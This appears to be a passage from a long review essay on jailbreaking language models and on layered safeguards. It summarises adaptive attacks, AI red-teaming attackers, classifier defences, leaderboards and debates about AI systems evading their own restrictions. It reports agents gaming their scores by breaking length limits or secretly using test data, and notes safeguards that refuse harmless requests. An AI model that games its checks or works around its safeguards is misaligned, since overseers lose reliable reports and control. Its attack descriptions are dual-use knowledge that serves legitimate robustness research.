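Defenders can also use more compute when the model answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let two of OpenAI's early reasoning models think for longer before replying. In many tests the attack's success rate fell towards zero, even though the models had no adversarial training for those tasks, but there were important exceptions. In later work, *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning made models consistently less robust if attackers could see the reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra thinking helps most when the model is already fairly robust.

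These results cover different contests between attackers and defenders, and neither side wins all of them. Attackers usually do better by changing their method than by putting more effort into the same one, because a defence that makes one kind of search hard can leave another easy.

### Attacks adapted to a defence

The largest differences in success rates between weak and strong search come from tests of published defences. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, designing or tuning an attack for each. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

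The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or standard search programs that took no account of the defence. Two defences against prompt injection work by marking off or repeating the trusted instructions. A standard set of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the adapted search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a defence that trained the model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Four of the defences were separate classifiers that screened for attacks. The adapted search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

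The search also succeeded more often when it had a description of the defence. One defence ran the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raised an alarm if the model took the same actions again. Without information about this check, the search beat the defence 76% of the time. With a full description, it found text that misdirected the model only on the first run, and it succeeded 95% of the time.

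Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on compute because they wanted to know whether each defence could withstand a determined attacker, not how much compute the attacker would need. Their results therefore show how often attacks succeed with a lot of compute, but not how that rate changes as compute increases. They also tested each defence in a research setting, mostly one at a time, while companies may combine several with account monitoring. But the results show that a defence's score against old attacks is very weak evidence of how it will perform against new ones, as the security-mindset argument predicts.

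### How much optimization is this?

One way to measure optimization pressure is by how small a fraction of the options a search selects. Keeping the best of two options is one bit of selection, and each doubling of the number of options adds another bit, so keeping the best of 100 is 6.6 bits and the best of 10,000 is 13.3. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, going from 6.6 to 13.3 bits raised the success rate of Best-of-N jailbreaking from 41% to 78%.

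The program does little optimization and no planning. Its ten-thousandth try at a request is no better chosen than its first. The rising curve also doesn't show by itself that strong optimization defeats safeguards, because 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ rises for any p above zero, just as someone who keeps rolling three dice will eventually get three sixes. Hughes and colleagues found that, for most requests to the models they tested, p was large enough for random tries to produce a harmful answer within 10,000 attempts.

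This supports the first part of the security-mindset argument, that good behaviour on ordinary inputs is little evidence of good behaviour under attack. It is weaker evidence that intelligent search finds failures that random search can't. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the dangerous inputs are so rare that random testing would never find one. The failures in Best-of-N were far more common than that, so they suggest a weak safeguard more than a powerful search.

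Directed search can find much rarer inputs than random sampling can because it builds on partial success. Specifying one of the roughly 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes would take about 300 bits. If one suffix in 10²⁰ worked, someone testing 10,000 at random would have almost no chance of finding one. A gradient search might find one in a few hundred steps, provided that suffixes that nearly work lead it toward one that does.

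Human ideas can also replace many random tries. Hughes and colleagues put a long series of examples of a chatbot complying with harmful requests before each garbled request. They then needed 274 tries instead of about 6,000 to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to comply with 74% of requests. The examples therefore cut the number of tries by a factor of about 22, which is equivalent to about 4.5 bits of random search, although on their own they worked for only 6.3% of requests.

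The best comparison of blind and directed search involves circuit breakers, a defence that retrains a model to resist jailbreaks. Best-of-N, which searches blindly, succeeded on 52% of requests to a model with this defence. Nasr and colleagues directed their search with an attacking model that learned from its scores, and succeeded on 100%. The two teams used different budgets and judging procedures, so the kind of search may not explain the whole gap.

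More search eventually stops helping if attackers run it on a different model from the one they want to jailbreak. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized suffixes on a small open model and then tried them on a larger one. Success on the larger model rose quickly at first, then levelled off at about 15% despite further optimization on the small model.

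## What changes when the attacker is itself an AI?

A language model can take over thinking up plausible prompts, the part of the search that people did best. In automated red teaming, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge, usually a third model, scores the answer. The attacker then either uses the score to write another prompt or is trained so that its high-scoring prompts become more likely.

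### From test questions to trained attackers

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, February 2022) described this loop nine months before ChatGPT was released. The attacker and target were both built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and the judge was a smaller model trained to recognize offensive replies. At first the attacker continued a list of questions to ask someone. It produced half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. After reinforcement learning that rewarded it for drawing offensive replies, its success rate rose above 40%. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible worked so well. The questions weren't quite jailbreaks, since most were ordinary conversation openers rather than attempts to get past a refusal.

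Later attackers targeted refusals directly. PAIR, a 2023 method that needs no training, shows the attacker model its earlier prompts, the target's replies and the judge's comments, and asks for a better prompt. Such attacks still work on recent models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran an automated campaign against three Claude models and counted an answer as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The models resisted most attacks, but each gave at least 620 harmful answers. Nearly all came from attacks that rewrote the prompt after a refusal, usually within the first one or two rewrites. Longer searches added little, so a little feedback explains these results better than strong optimization does.

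Training improves an attacker much more on the goals it trained on than on others. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used reinforcement learning on a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. The model's success rate rose from 34% to 85% on familiar goals, but only from 21% to 29% on new ones. One remedy is to keep training the attacker during the attack. *Red-TTT* (2026) updated the attacker's weights during each request, which raised average success within 120 tries from 56% to 72%.

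A trained attacker can learn only if some of its attempts score higher than others. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, chose requests about drugs, explosives and chemical weapons that had never succeeded in thousands of attempts on two open models. Training an attacker directly against the target failed completely in 11 of 12 cases, because nearly every prompt met a refusal and scored zero. They then made versions of the target that refused less, and trained the attacker against the easiest first and the real target last. The attacker found jailbreaks in all 12 cases, although the share of its prompts that worked ranged from under 1% to 61%.

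A safeguard that almost never partly fails can therefore stop this kind of search, at least for a while, because it leaves few near misses to learn from. But anyone who has the model's weights can weaken a copy of the model to create near misses.

The largest published attempt to train an attacker is OpenAI's GPT-Red (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained the attacker with about as much computing power as the company uses for reinforcement learning on its main models. Most of the training was on prompt injection, with less on jailbreaks. GPT-Red typically controls one piece of outside text, such as an email or a search result, and can test drafts on the target before submitting an attack. It earns a reward if the attack works. The defending models train at the same time and earn rewards for resisting the attack and finishing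 their original task.

In smaller trial runs of this method, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist a strategy, and the attacker then moved on to another. This resembles the rounds of patching in Arbital's story about the happiness-maximizing AI, except that the new strategies weren't always similar to the old ones. Early attacks told the model to ignore its instructions, while later ones imitated the model's own reasoning, the same trick that Ye and colleagues traced to role confusion.

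OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest, while human contestants succeeded in 13%. Ordinary GPT-5.5, which lacks GPT-Red's special training, did about as well as people when it had to submit an attack untested, and better when it could try drafts on the target first, so the training accounts for only part of GPT-Red's lead. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

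Anthropic announced a similar system, Anvil, in November 2026. It is built on Claude and looks for weaknesses in the safeguards of the company's own models. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news article, Anvil found more serious jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 combinations in biosecurity tests, and equally serious ones in the other. The article also reports that people in an earlier bounty programme for a biosecurity classifier spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight test questions.

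### Agents that write attack algorithms

The AI attackers described so far write prompts, but the coding agents in *Claudini* wrote the search algorithms that produce adversarial suffixes. Each agent started with a library of 33 published algorithms and their results. It then repeatedly proposed a new algorithm, wrote the code, ran it with a fixed amount of computing power and looked at the score.

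The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. Claude Opus 4.6 developed algorithms to find a suffix that would make the model label a harmful request as safe. It developed them on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 others. The best published algorithm succeeded on 47.5% of these. Two independent runs, each of 100 experiments, produced algorithms that succeeded on 75% and 80%.

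For the second test, the agents practised by developing algorithms to make small open models output ten randomly chosen tokens. The researchers then used those algorithms for prompt injection against a 70-billion-parameter Meta model that had been trained to resist it and that the agents had never worked on.

| Author of the algorithm | Loss on new random targets (lower is better) | Success against the Meta model |
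|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.10 | 92% |
| People, with automatic tuning of the settings | 2.45 | 82% |

A fourth agent, GLM-5.1, did worse than the tuned human algorithms on the random targets. All of these attacks need the target's weights, so they don't directly threaten a closed chatbot.

The agents depended heavily on earlier human work. In another experiment, they started with only the 2023 algorithm of Zou and colleagues, plus internet access. Their best loss in practice rose from 0.12 to 2.12 for Opus 4.6 and from 1.06 to 6.03 for GPT-5.5. This comparison measured loss, not successful attacks, so it doesn't show how many jailbreaks the agents would have missed. Opus 4.6 still beat the best published algorithm at its standard settings, which had a loss of 3.78, but partly by finding another published method online. Even with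 the full library, most of the progress came from combining known methods and adjusting their settings. New ideas were rare and mostly concerned how to get a stuck search moving again.

When one Claude run had no real improvements left, it began to game its own score, for example by exceeding the limit on suffix length. These changes lowered the loss but didn't help on the held-out requests.

### Reasoning models and the capability gap

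A good enough model needs very little set-up to act as an attacker. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, gave four reasoning models written instructions to jailbreak nine other models in ten-turn conversations. The attackers started with small talk and escalated gradually. For 68 of 70 harmful requests, at least one conversation ended in an answer with the maximum harm score.

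That 97% is easy to misread because it counts a request as successful if any of 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a success. For individual targets, the share of requests that succeeded with at least one attacker ranged from 90% for DeepSeek-V3 to 2.86%, or two requests, for Claude 4 Sonnet. When asked directly, no model gave a maximally harmful answer more than 4.3% of the time. The attackers mostly used persuasive tactics listed in their instructions and added little of their own. Qwen3, one of the attackers, succeeded on only 13% of requests, largely because it kept telling its targets what it was planning.

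Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied how an attack's success depends on the relative ability of attacker and target. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs with PAIR and three similar methods, on 50 harmful requests with up to 25 tries each. They measured ability by score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Better models were better attackers and also harder targets, and success fell quickly once the target's score passed the attacker's.

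They expressed this as a formula. The logit of a proportion p is log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and grows without limit as p approaches 100%. If a and t are the exam scores of attacker and target, the gap between them is logit(a) − logit(t). For the typical target,

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The formula gives these predictions:

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success rate |
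|---|---|---|
| 73% | 50% | 72% |
| 62% | 62% | 31% |
| 50% | 73% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 88% | 1.4% |

On this account, people will find jailbreaking harder as models become more capable than they are, but each stronger open model will make existing chatbots easier to break. This is a problem for the simple claim that strong optimizers beat safeguards, because in this study the strength of the target mattered as much as that of the search.

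A model's exam score is a rough guide to its ability at both attack and defence. Four early Llama models resisted jailbreaks far better than their scores predicted, perhaps because of heavy safety training, which also made the Llama 2 models refuse harmless requests. Specialized training can also make a weak model a strong attacker. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes attackers with only a billion parameters that jailbroke much larger models.

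### The same search used for defence

Developers can train a model on attacks that another model finds, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red. The finished model failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attack comes in the user's own message. A harder test covered injections hidden in outside material, and was made up of GPT-Red's strongest attacks and scenarios left out of training. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these, depending on the category. For jailbreaks specifically, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on one graphics processor, to search automatically for universal ones.

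AI agents can also invent defences. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten problems, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and deception. For each problem, five agents proposed ways to retrain a small open model, and each proposal got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. A separate program scored the retrained model on several public tests and disqualified it if its general abilities had clearly declined. The agents could see one another's results and kept improving on them for up to 48 hours.

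Each test measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean across tests, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. The jailbreak tests used adversarial suffixes, role-play and reworded requests. The best of 152 methods closed 67% of the gap. For the other nine problems, the figure ranged from 26% for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) to 96% for reward hacking.

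Chen and colleagues also withheld one test per problem from the agents. The top-ranked method improved on the original model in all ten withheld tests. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though the increase was smallest for the jailbreak method, from 3.8 to 7 billion parameters. When agents worked towards a single test, the improvement did not generalize.

The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 human safety researchers on all seven problems for which people made proposals. Chen and colleagues don't consider the comparison fair, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. They add that the winning score is probably too high because it is the highest of about 150 noisy scores, which is another example of the optimizer's curse. They excluded the 2.4% of the 1,601 agent runs in which they detected cheating, such as secretly using test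 data.

This is good evidence that agents can strengthen a small model against known kinds of jailbreak, but weaker evidence about how it would fare against a determined attacker. In a further check, another model probed the retrained models in conversations of up to five turns. That is a much lighter test than the adapted searches Nasr and colleagues used to break 12 published defences.

### Ability and motive

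AI systems can now find loopholes in safeguards, sometimes faster than people and sometimes in models that people had already tried hard to break. This supports the older warnings about what AI systems would be able to do. It is also better evidence than the success of randomly garbled prompts, because AI attackers use what they learn from failed attempts.

But in all of these studies, people told the AI to attack, and several attackers refused at first. Panfilov and colleagues retrained theirs on about 1,500 harmful examples because models with safety training usually won't take part in red teaming. Burzyński and colleagues also ran into refusals. In conversations recorded by Hagendorff and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew after it had succeeded, citing ethical constraints.

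These refusals are weak evidence about what an AI would do without being asked. A model that refuses an explicit request to attack might still bypass a rule that blocked some other task, and the agents that gamed their own scores were not told to do so.

### A model that attacks its own copy

In a few of these cases, the attacker and the target are nearly the same model. Perez and colleagues used Gopher to attack Gopher. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned to break it. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes Anvil, which uses Claude to find jailbreaks in Anthropic's own models. These cases can seem closer to the older arguments, in which an AI defeats its own restrictions.

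If a copy of a model can break that model's safety training, then the model's good behaviour depends on it not looking for a way past the safeguards, rather than on the safeguards being too hard for it to defeat. The non-adversarial principle rests on the same distinction.

The other reason is that a copy is always as capable as its target. On the curve of Panfilov and colleagues, a person or an old model falls behind as targets improve, but the capability gap between a model and its copy stays at zero, where the curve predicts success on about 31% of requests. If that held for future models, greater capability alone would not make them safe from their own copies. But the curve is based on models from 2025 and earlier, and better safety training could lower the figure.

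The main reason not to count an AI attacker's jailbreaks as evidence is that nobody's restrictions are holding the attacker back. Arbital's AI gets round a rule because the rule blocks something it is trying to achieve. GPT-Red does what its operators want, and they use its successful attacks to train the next model.

The attacker also works under much easier conditions than a model trying to escape its own safeguards while in use. It can fail hundreds of times without consequence, and in many of these set-ups it gets a judge's score for how close each attempt came. A model trying to escape would have no such judge, and its operators might notice the first failed attempt.

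It also isn't clear that being a copy helps. By the end of its training, GPT-Red was no longer much like GPT-5.5, and it had practised on many different defenders. In an early run against nine of them, attacks found for one often failed on the others, which suggests that it learned to probe each target rather than relying on knowledge of itself. A fair test would compare a copy with an unrelated model of equal ability, giving both the same number of tries. If the copy did no better, any equally able attacker would be just as informative.

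## Do layered defences that raise the cost of jailbreaks count against the argument?

An attacker has only one safeguard to beat when a chatbot's refusals depend on training alone. Since 2025 some leading companies have put several safeguards around their most capable models, and the best-defended models now take far more work to jailbreak. Anyone who thinks search will always find a gap needs to explain this increase in difficulty.

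### How layers work together

A well-defended chatbot has at least four layers: safety training, classifiers on both the request and the answer, account monitoring, and quick patches for newly discovered jailbreaks. The company monitors accounts for signs of misuse across many conversations so that it can ban the people responsible.

A jailbreak prompt has to get past both the model's training and the classifiers, and a trick that works on one can fail on another. An attacker might disguise a request so well that the input classifier misses it, but the model may not understand it either. If the model understands and answers in plain words, the output classifier can check the answer. The attacker could ask for an answer in code, but developers can train the input classifier to block such requests.

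Suppose one prompt in 100 gets past each of three layers, and the layers fail independently. Then only one prompt in a million gets past all three. Real layers are less independent, especially if a company builds a classifier from the same model it guards. The multiplication also fails if attackers can tell which layer stopped them, because they can find a way past one layer, keep it, and start on the next. At about 100 tries per layer, they need about 300 tries instead of a million.

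Monitoring helps in a different way, by limiting the number of tries. In the Best-of-N experiments, reliably cutting attackers off after 100 tries at a request, instead of 10,000, would have nearly halved their success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Attackers could get around such a limit by opening new accounts.

### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind that Anthropic built. The system starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. The list for chemical weapons, for example, permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training uses the list to write many harmful and harmless requests and answers. Anthropic then translates, rewords and disguises these examples, partly with known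 jailbreaks, and trains two classifiers on them. To cover a new threat, the developers can edit the list and generate new examples.

One classifier reads the input. The other reads the answer as the model writes it, estimates after every token how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and cuts the answer off if the estimate gets too high.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers spent between 3,200 and 7,400 hours trying. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. When answers had to be about as detailed as an unguarded model's,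 no attacker got more than six questions answered across all their reports.

The researchers also tested a sample of the attackers' prompts against different sets of safeguards:

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The success rate is low even with no safeguards, probably because attackers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers. Safety training barely changed how often these prompts succeeded, while the two classifiers together cut their success rate by a factor of 28.

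Sharma and colleagues argue that a partial failure matters less than it might seem, because making a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each of ten steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is about 0.6%. This is only an illustration, since someone who gets stuck on one step could look for help elsewhere.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, and a filter that blocks that much will block most attacks too. Anthropic then built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons. It raised refusals of ordinary conversations by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests that included unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak, it cut attackers' success rate from 86% to less than 5%.

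In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration of a later version to the public for a week. Four people got past its defences on all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Even in the first test, the attackers found weaknesses outside the classifiers. The most successful attackers mainly exploited the scoring, either by rewording a question until it sounded innocent or by eliciting very long answers that scored points through their length. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it worked only because a bug let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier raised an alarm. This fits the claim in Yudkowsky's security dialogue that a search can find possibilities the designer never considered.

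According to Anthropic, government testers later got past early versions of the classifiers by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the text. This is a prompt injection, the same kind of attack that beat Armstrong and Gorman's screener in December 2022. The testers also developed a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges in an encoding. In response, Anthropic fixed that flaw and redesigned the safeguards.

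Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) presented a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Anthropic describes it as a two-stage system in which a light classifier handles the vast majority of conversations and passes doubtful ones to a stronger classifier. This makes the system cheaper to run and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Anthropic also developed probes that read the model's internal activity. An attacker may be able to hide the meaning of a request from a separate filter, but the model has to understand the request to answer it, so its internal activity may reveal the meaning.

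### Expert hours per universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests companies' safeguards by posing as an attacker. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. On the earlier model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. The later model took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. AISI expected a novice to need far longer.

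Even so, it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards.

The improvement was also limited to certain models and subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) said that a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. An attacker who has the weights can switch off any outside classifier and train away the model's refusals at little expense.

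AISI found little connection between how capable a model was and how well it resisted human attackers in a public competition. Differences in scores on a standard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes most of the variation to how much effort companies put into their defences. Panfilov and colleagues, by contrast, found that more capable models were harder to jailbreak, but their attackers were AI models with at most 25 tries per request. If AISI is right, a company can't rely on its next model being harder to jailbreak just because it is more capable.

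### The same attacks on rival models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI in July 2026, compared companies directly. The researchers collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, such as role-play, fake authority and encodings, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations on each model, plus 500 chosen by an experienced red teamer. The requests covered five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three-quarters of the 72 requests in any one subject.

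| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than as actual prices.

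The expert's choices worked 77% of the time on Grok and 46% on Gemini, compared with 6% and 2% for random choices. But the expert did best in the same subjects where random search had done best, and failed against the two models that random search had also failed to break.

The figure of more than $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a lower limit that depends on how much FAR.AI searched. Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random samples is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or 300,000 of the 100 million combinations. The scoring could also have missed some, because the automated judges failed to detect 24% of real successes in a check against human labels. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 68% and fall short of the threshold.

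More importantly, Timm and colleagues left out any attack that adapts to the target's replies, mainly because of the expense. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. In the automated campaign against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 that June, fixed disguises had almost always failed, but revising the prompt had sometimes worked. Franco (2026) concluded from that campaign that even the best-tested models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure".

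The two studies are consistent, because Franco counted single harmful answers and Timm and colleagues counted only methods that worked across a whole subject. A model can give many separate harmful answers even if nobody has found a universal jailbreak for it. Neither study covers the newer models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had released by the end of the year.

FAR.AI's comparison also shows that a company can strengthen its defences in one subject and leave others vulnerable. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests to Grok 4.3, but none for its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

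DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, did even worse in an earlier test by the same organization. That May, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported that the model refused every harmful request the researchers made plainly, but that three simple attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject. One of them was a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the previous DeepSeek model. It worked unchanged and took an attacker about 15 minutes. Nobody can patch copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

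The jailbroken DeepSeek model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. This is evidence that jailbreaks don't degrade a model's answers enough to make them useless, though the test didn't show whether the answers would help someone cause real harm.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that an attacker who fails with one model will probably try another, so public safety depends heavily on the weakest capable model. But the argument about search is that a strong search will beat even a good safeguard. The best-defended models matter most for that claim, since a model that falls to a recycled jailbreak hardly tests it.

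### The suspension of Fable 5

Fable 5 was released on 9 June 2026. Soon afterwards, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model with prompts, and Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak. Then, on 12 June, the US government issued an order barring foreign nationals from using the model.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it.

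Moussouris had said that the model was working as intended. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* called the finding a jailbreak, because the safeguards were supposed to block searches for vulnerabilities. Anthropic accepted that the technique had unlocked something its classifiers would normally block, but said that this was only routine defensive work.

The company could hold both views because it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers should get answers only to the harmless requests inside that margin.

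After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers are meant to stop. Fixing simple or known flaws counts as benign. Finding flaws that other models can also find counts as low-risk, although the classifiers still block much of it. Developing exploits counts as high-risk, and Anthropic intends to block it. By this list, most of what Amazon obtained was fairly innocent, but the exploit code is harder to dismiss. The finding seems to be a narrow jailbreak that gave an attacker almost nothing new.

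Anthropic has also proposed a five-level scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools gets the lowest level, zero, however easily it works. For example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the Log4Shell vulnerability would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today, because every scanner now detects that vulnerability. If Anthropic's tests of other models are right, Amazon's finding would probably score zero too. Judging a jailbreak by what it adds makes sense, although Anthropic has an obvious interest in that score.

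The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Bove (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the decision. Lutnick reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and notify the government of malicious activity.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The company therefore stopped a known jailbreak within weeks, but made the product somewhat less useful.

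### Higher costs and stronger searchers

Jailbreaks are getting harder, which refutes the most pessimistic conclusions that Mowshowitz and others drew from ChatGPT's first week. Patches and added layers of defence have clearly helped, though nobody has fixed the problem completely. The best-defended models are now fairly close to the ordinary level of computer security that Alexander thought OpenAI might reach.

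The nearest-unblocked-strategy argument is harder to refute this way. Under that argument, patches can have some effect but fail once the searcher can consider more options, which is compatible with a rise from 10 minutes to seven hours for a human expert. A defence that kept working as searchers became much stronger would count against it. AISI compared different models against human attackers, so its results can't provide that evidence.

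The safety margin is a more direct answer to the argument. If a developer blocks a wide area around the dangerous requests, the nearest unblocked request may be useless to an attacker. This works best when few legitimate requests resemble the harmful ones. AISI suggests that such subjects may be easier to defend, and it saw the most progress on biological misuse. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders do such similar work that a wide margin blocks a lot of useful work. Arbital's third premise, that nobody can say exactly which outcomes are acceptable, therefore still applies, but part of the result is now that the model refuses harmless requests.

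Other layers work better against some attackers than others. In its statement on the suspension, Anthropic said people would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. It aimed to make them very expensive and to catch attackers through monitoring, and it required 30-day retention of customers' data for this purpose. That plan depends on attackers failing many times first, where the company can see them. An attacker who needed only a few tries, or who could practise on a private copy of the same defences, would leave much less for the monitors to detect. Account bans also wouldn't stop a searcher that doesn't need an account.

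In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Coral asks for a single defence that is sufficient by itself. Fable 5 doesn't have one, since Anthropic concedes that none of the model's safety mechanisms is perfect alone. Together, though, they have worked better than Coral's remarks about hiding seven keys might suggest, at least against the people and programs that have attacked them so far.

The attackers searching for jailbreaks are already getting stronger. Anthropic's Anvil outdid human testers in biosecurity tests, so jailbreaks that take people many hours to find may not stay that hard to find. For now, the companies with the strongest AI attackers can run them first and patch what they find. This advantage shrinks as outsiders get comparable models, and AISI estimated in late 2025 that the best open models were only four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

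## Is a human attacker like an AI working against its own safeguards?

A person who jailbreaks a chatbot looks for a loophole in the chatbot's safeguards, whereas the older arguments are about an AI that looks for a way past restrictions on itself. Critics of the comparison think this difference is enough to reject it.

### Pope's objection

*My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), by the alignment researcher Quintin Pope, responds to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky argued that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope put the chance at about 5%. He also criticized the security mindset, the habit of assuming that something will search for every flaw.

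Computer security is hard because the opponent adapts. Pope argues that a defence that stops 99% of new attacks will stop almost none once attackers have studied it. Training an AI to have good values is different, because nothing in the training process is trying to defeat the method. If a method works 99% of the time, using it once doesn't make it less likely to work the next time.

Pope accepts that jailbreaks are an exception, since some users do search for inputs that make a chatbot misbehave. But "ChatGPT isn't trying to jailbreak itself", Pope writes, and it doesn't steer ordinary conversations towards inputs that would let it break OpenAI's rules.

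Pope claims that some combination of pain, hunger and exhaustion would make anyone behave badly, however moral they are. Nobody concludes from this that everyone is immoral, and decent people try to stay out of such situations. Pope thinks an AI should be judged the same way, by whether it steers towards or away from inputs that would break its values. An AI that steers away from them could be safe even if it can be jailbroken, and Pope expects this to be much easier to achieve than perfect immunity.

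To show that chatbots already pass a weak version of the test, Pope asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 about being jailbroken, and both answers suggested they would rather not be. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI had trained both models to give answers that human raters like, and raters would probably like that answer whether or not it predicted what the model would do. ChatGPT's behaviour in millions of ordinary conversations is better evidence, though ChatGPT had little to gain by breaking a rule in those conversations.

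The comparison with people also makes the chatbots of 2023 look more robust than they were. Most people abandon their morals only under real hardship, but anyone could get a chatbot to abandon its own by pasting in a paragraph copied from a website. This is a serious problem if other people want to misuse the model, but it matters less if the worry is about what the model would do by itself.

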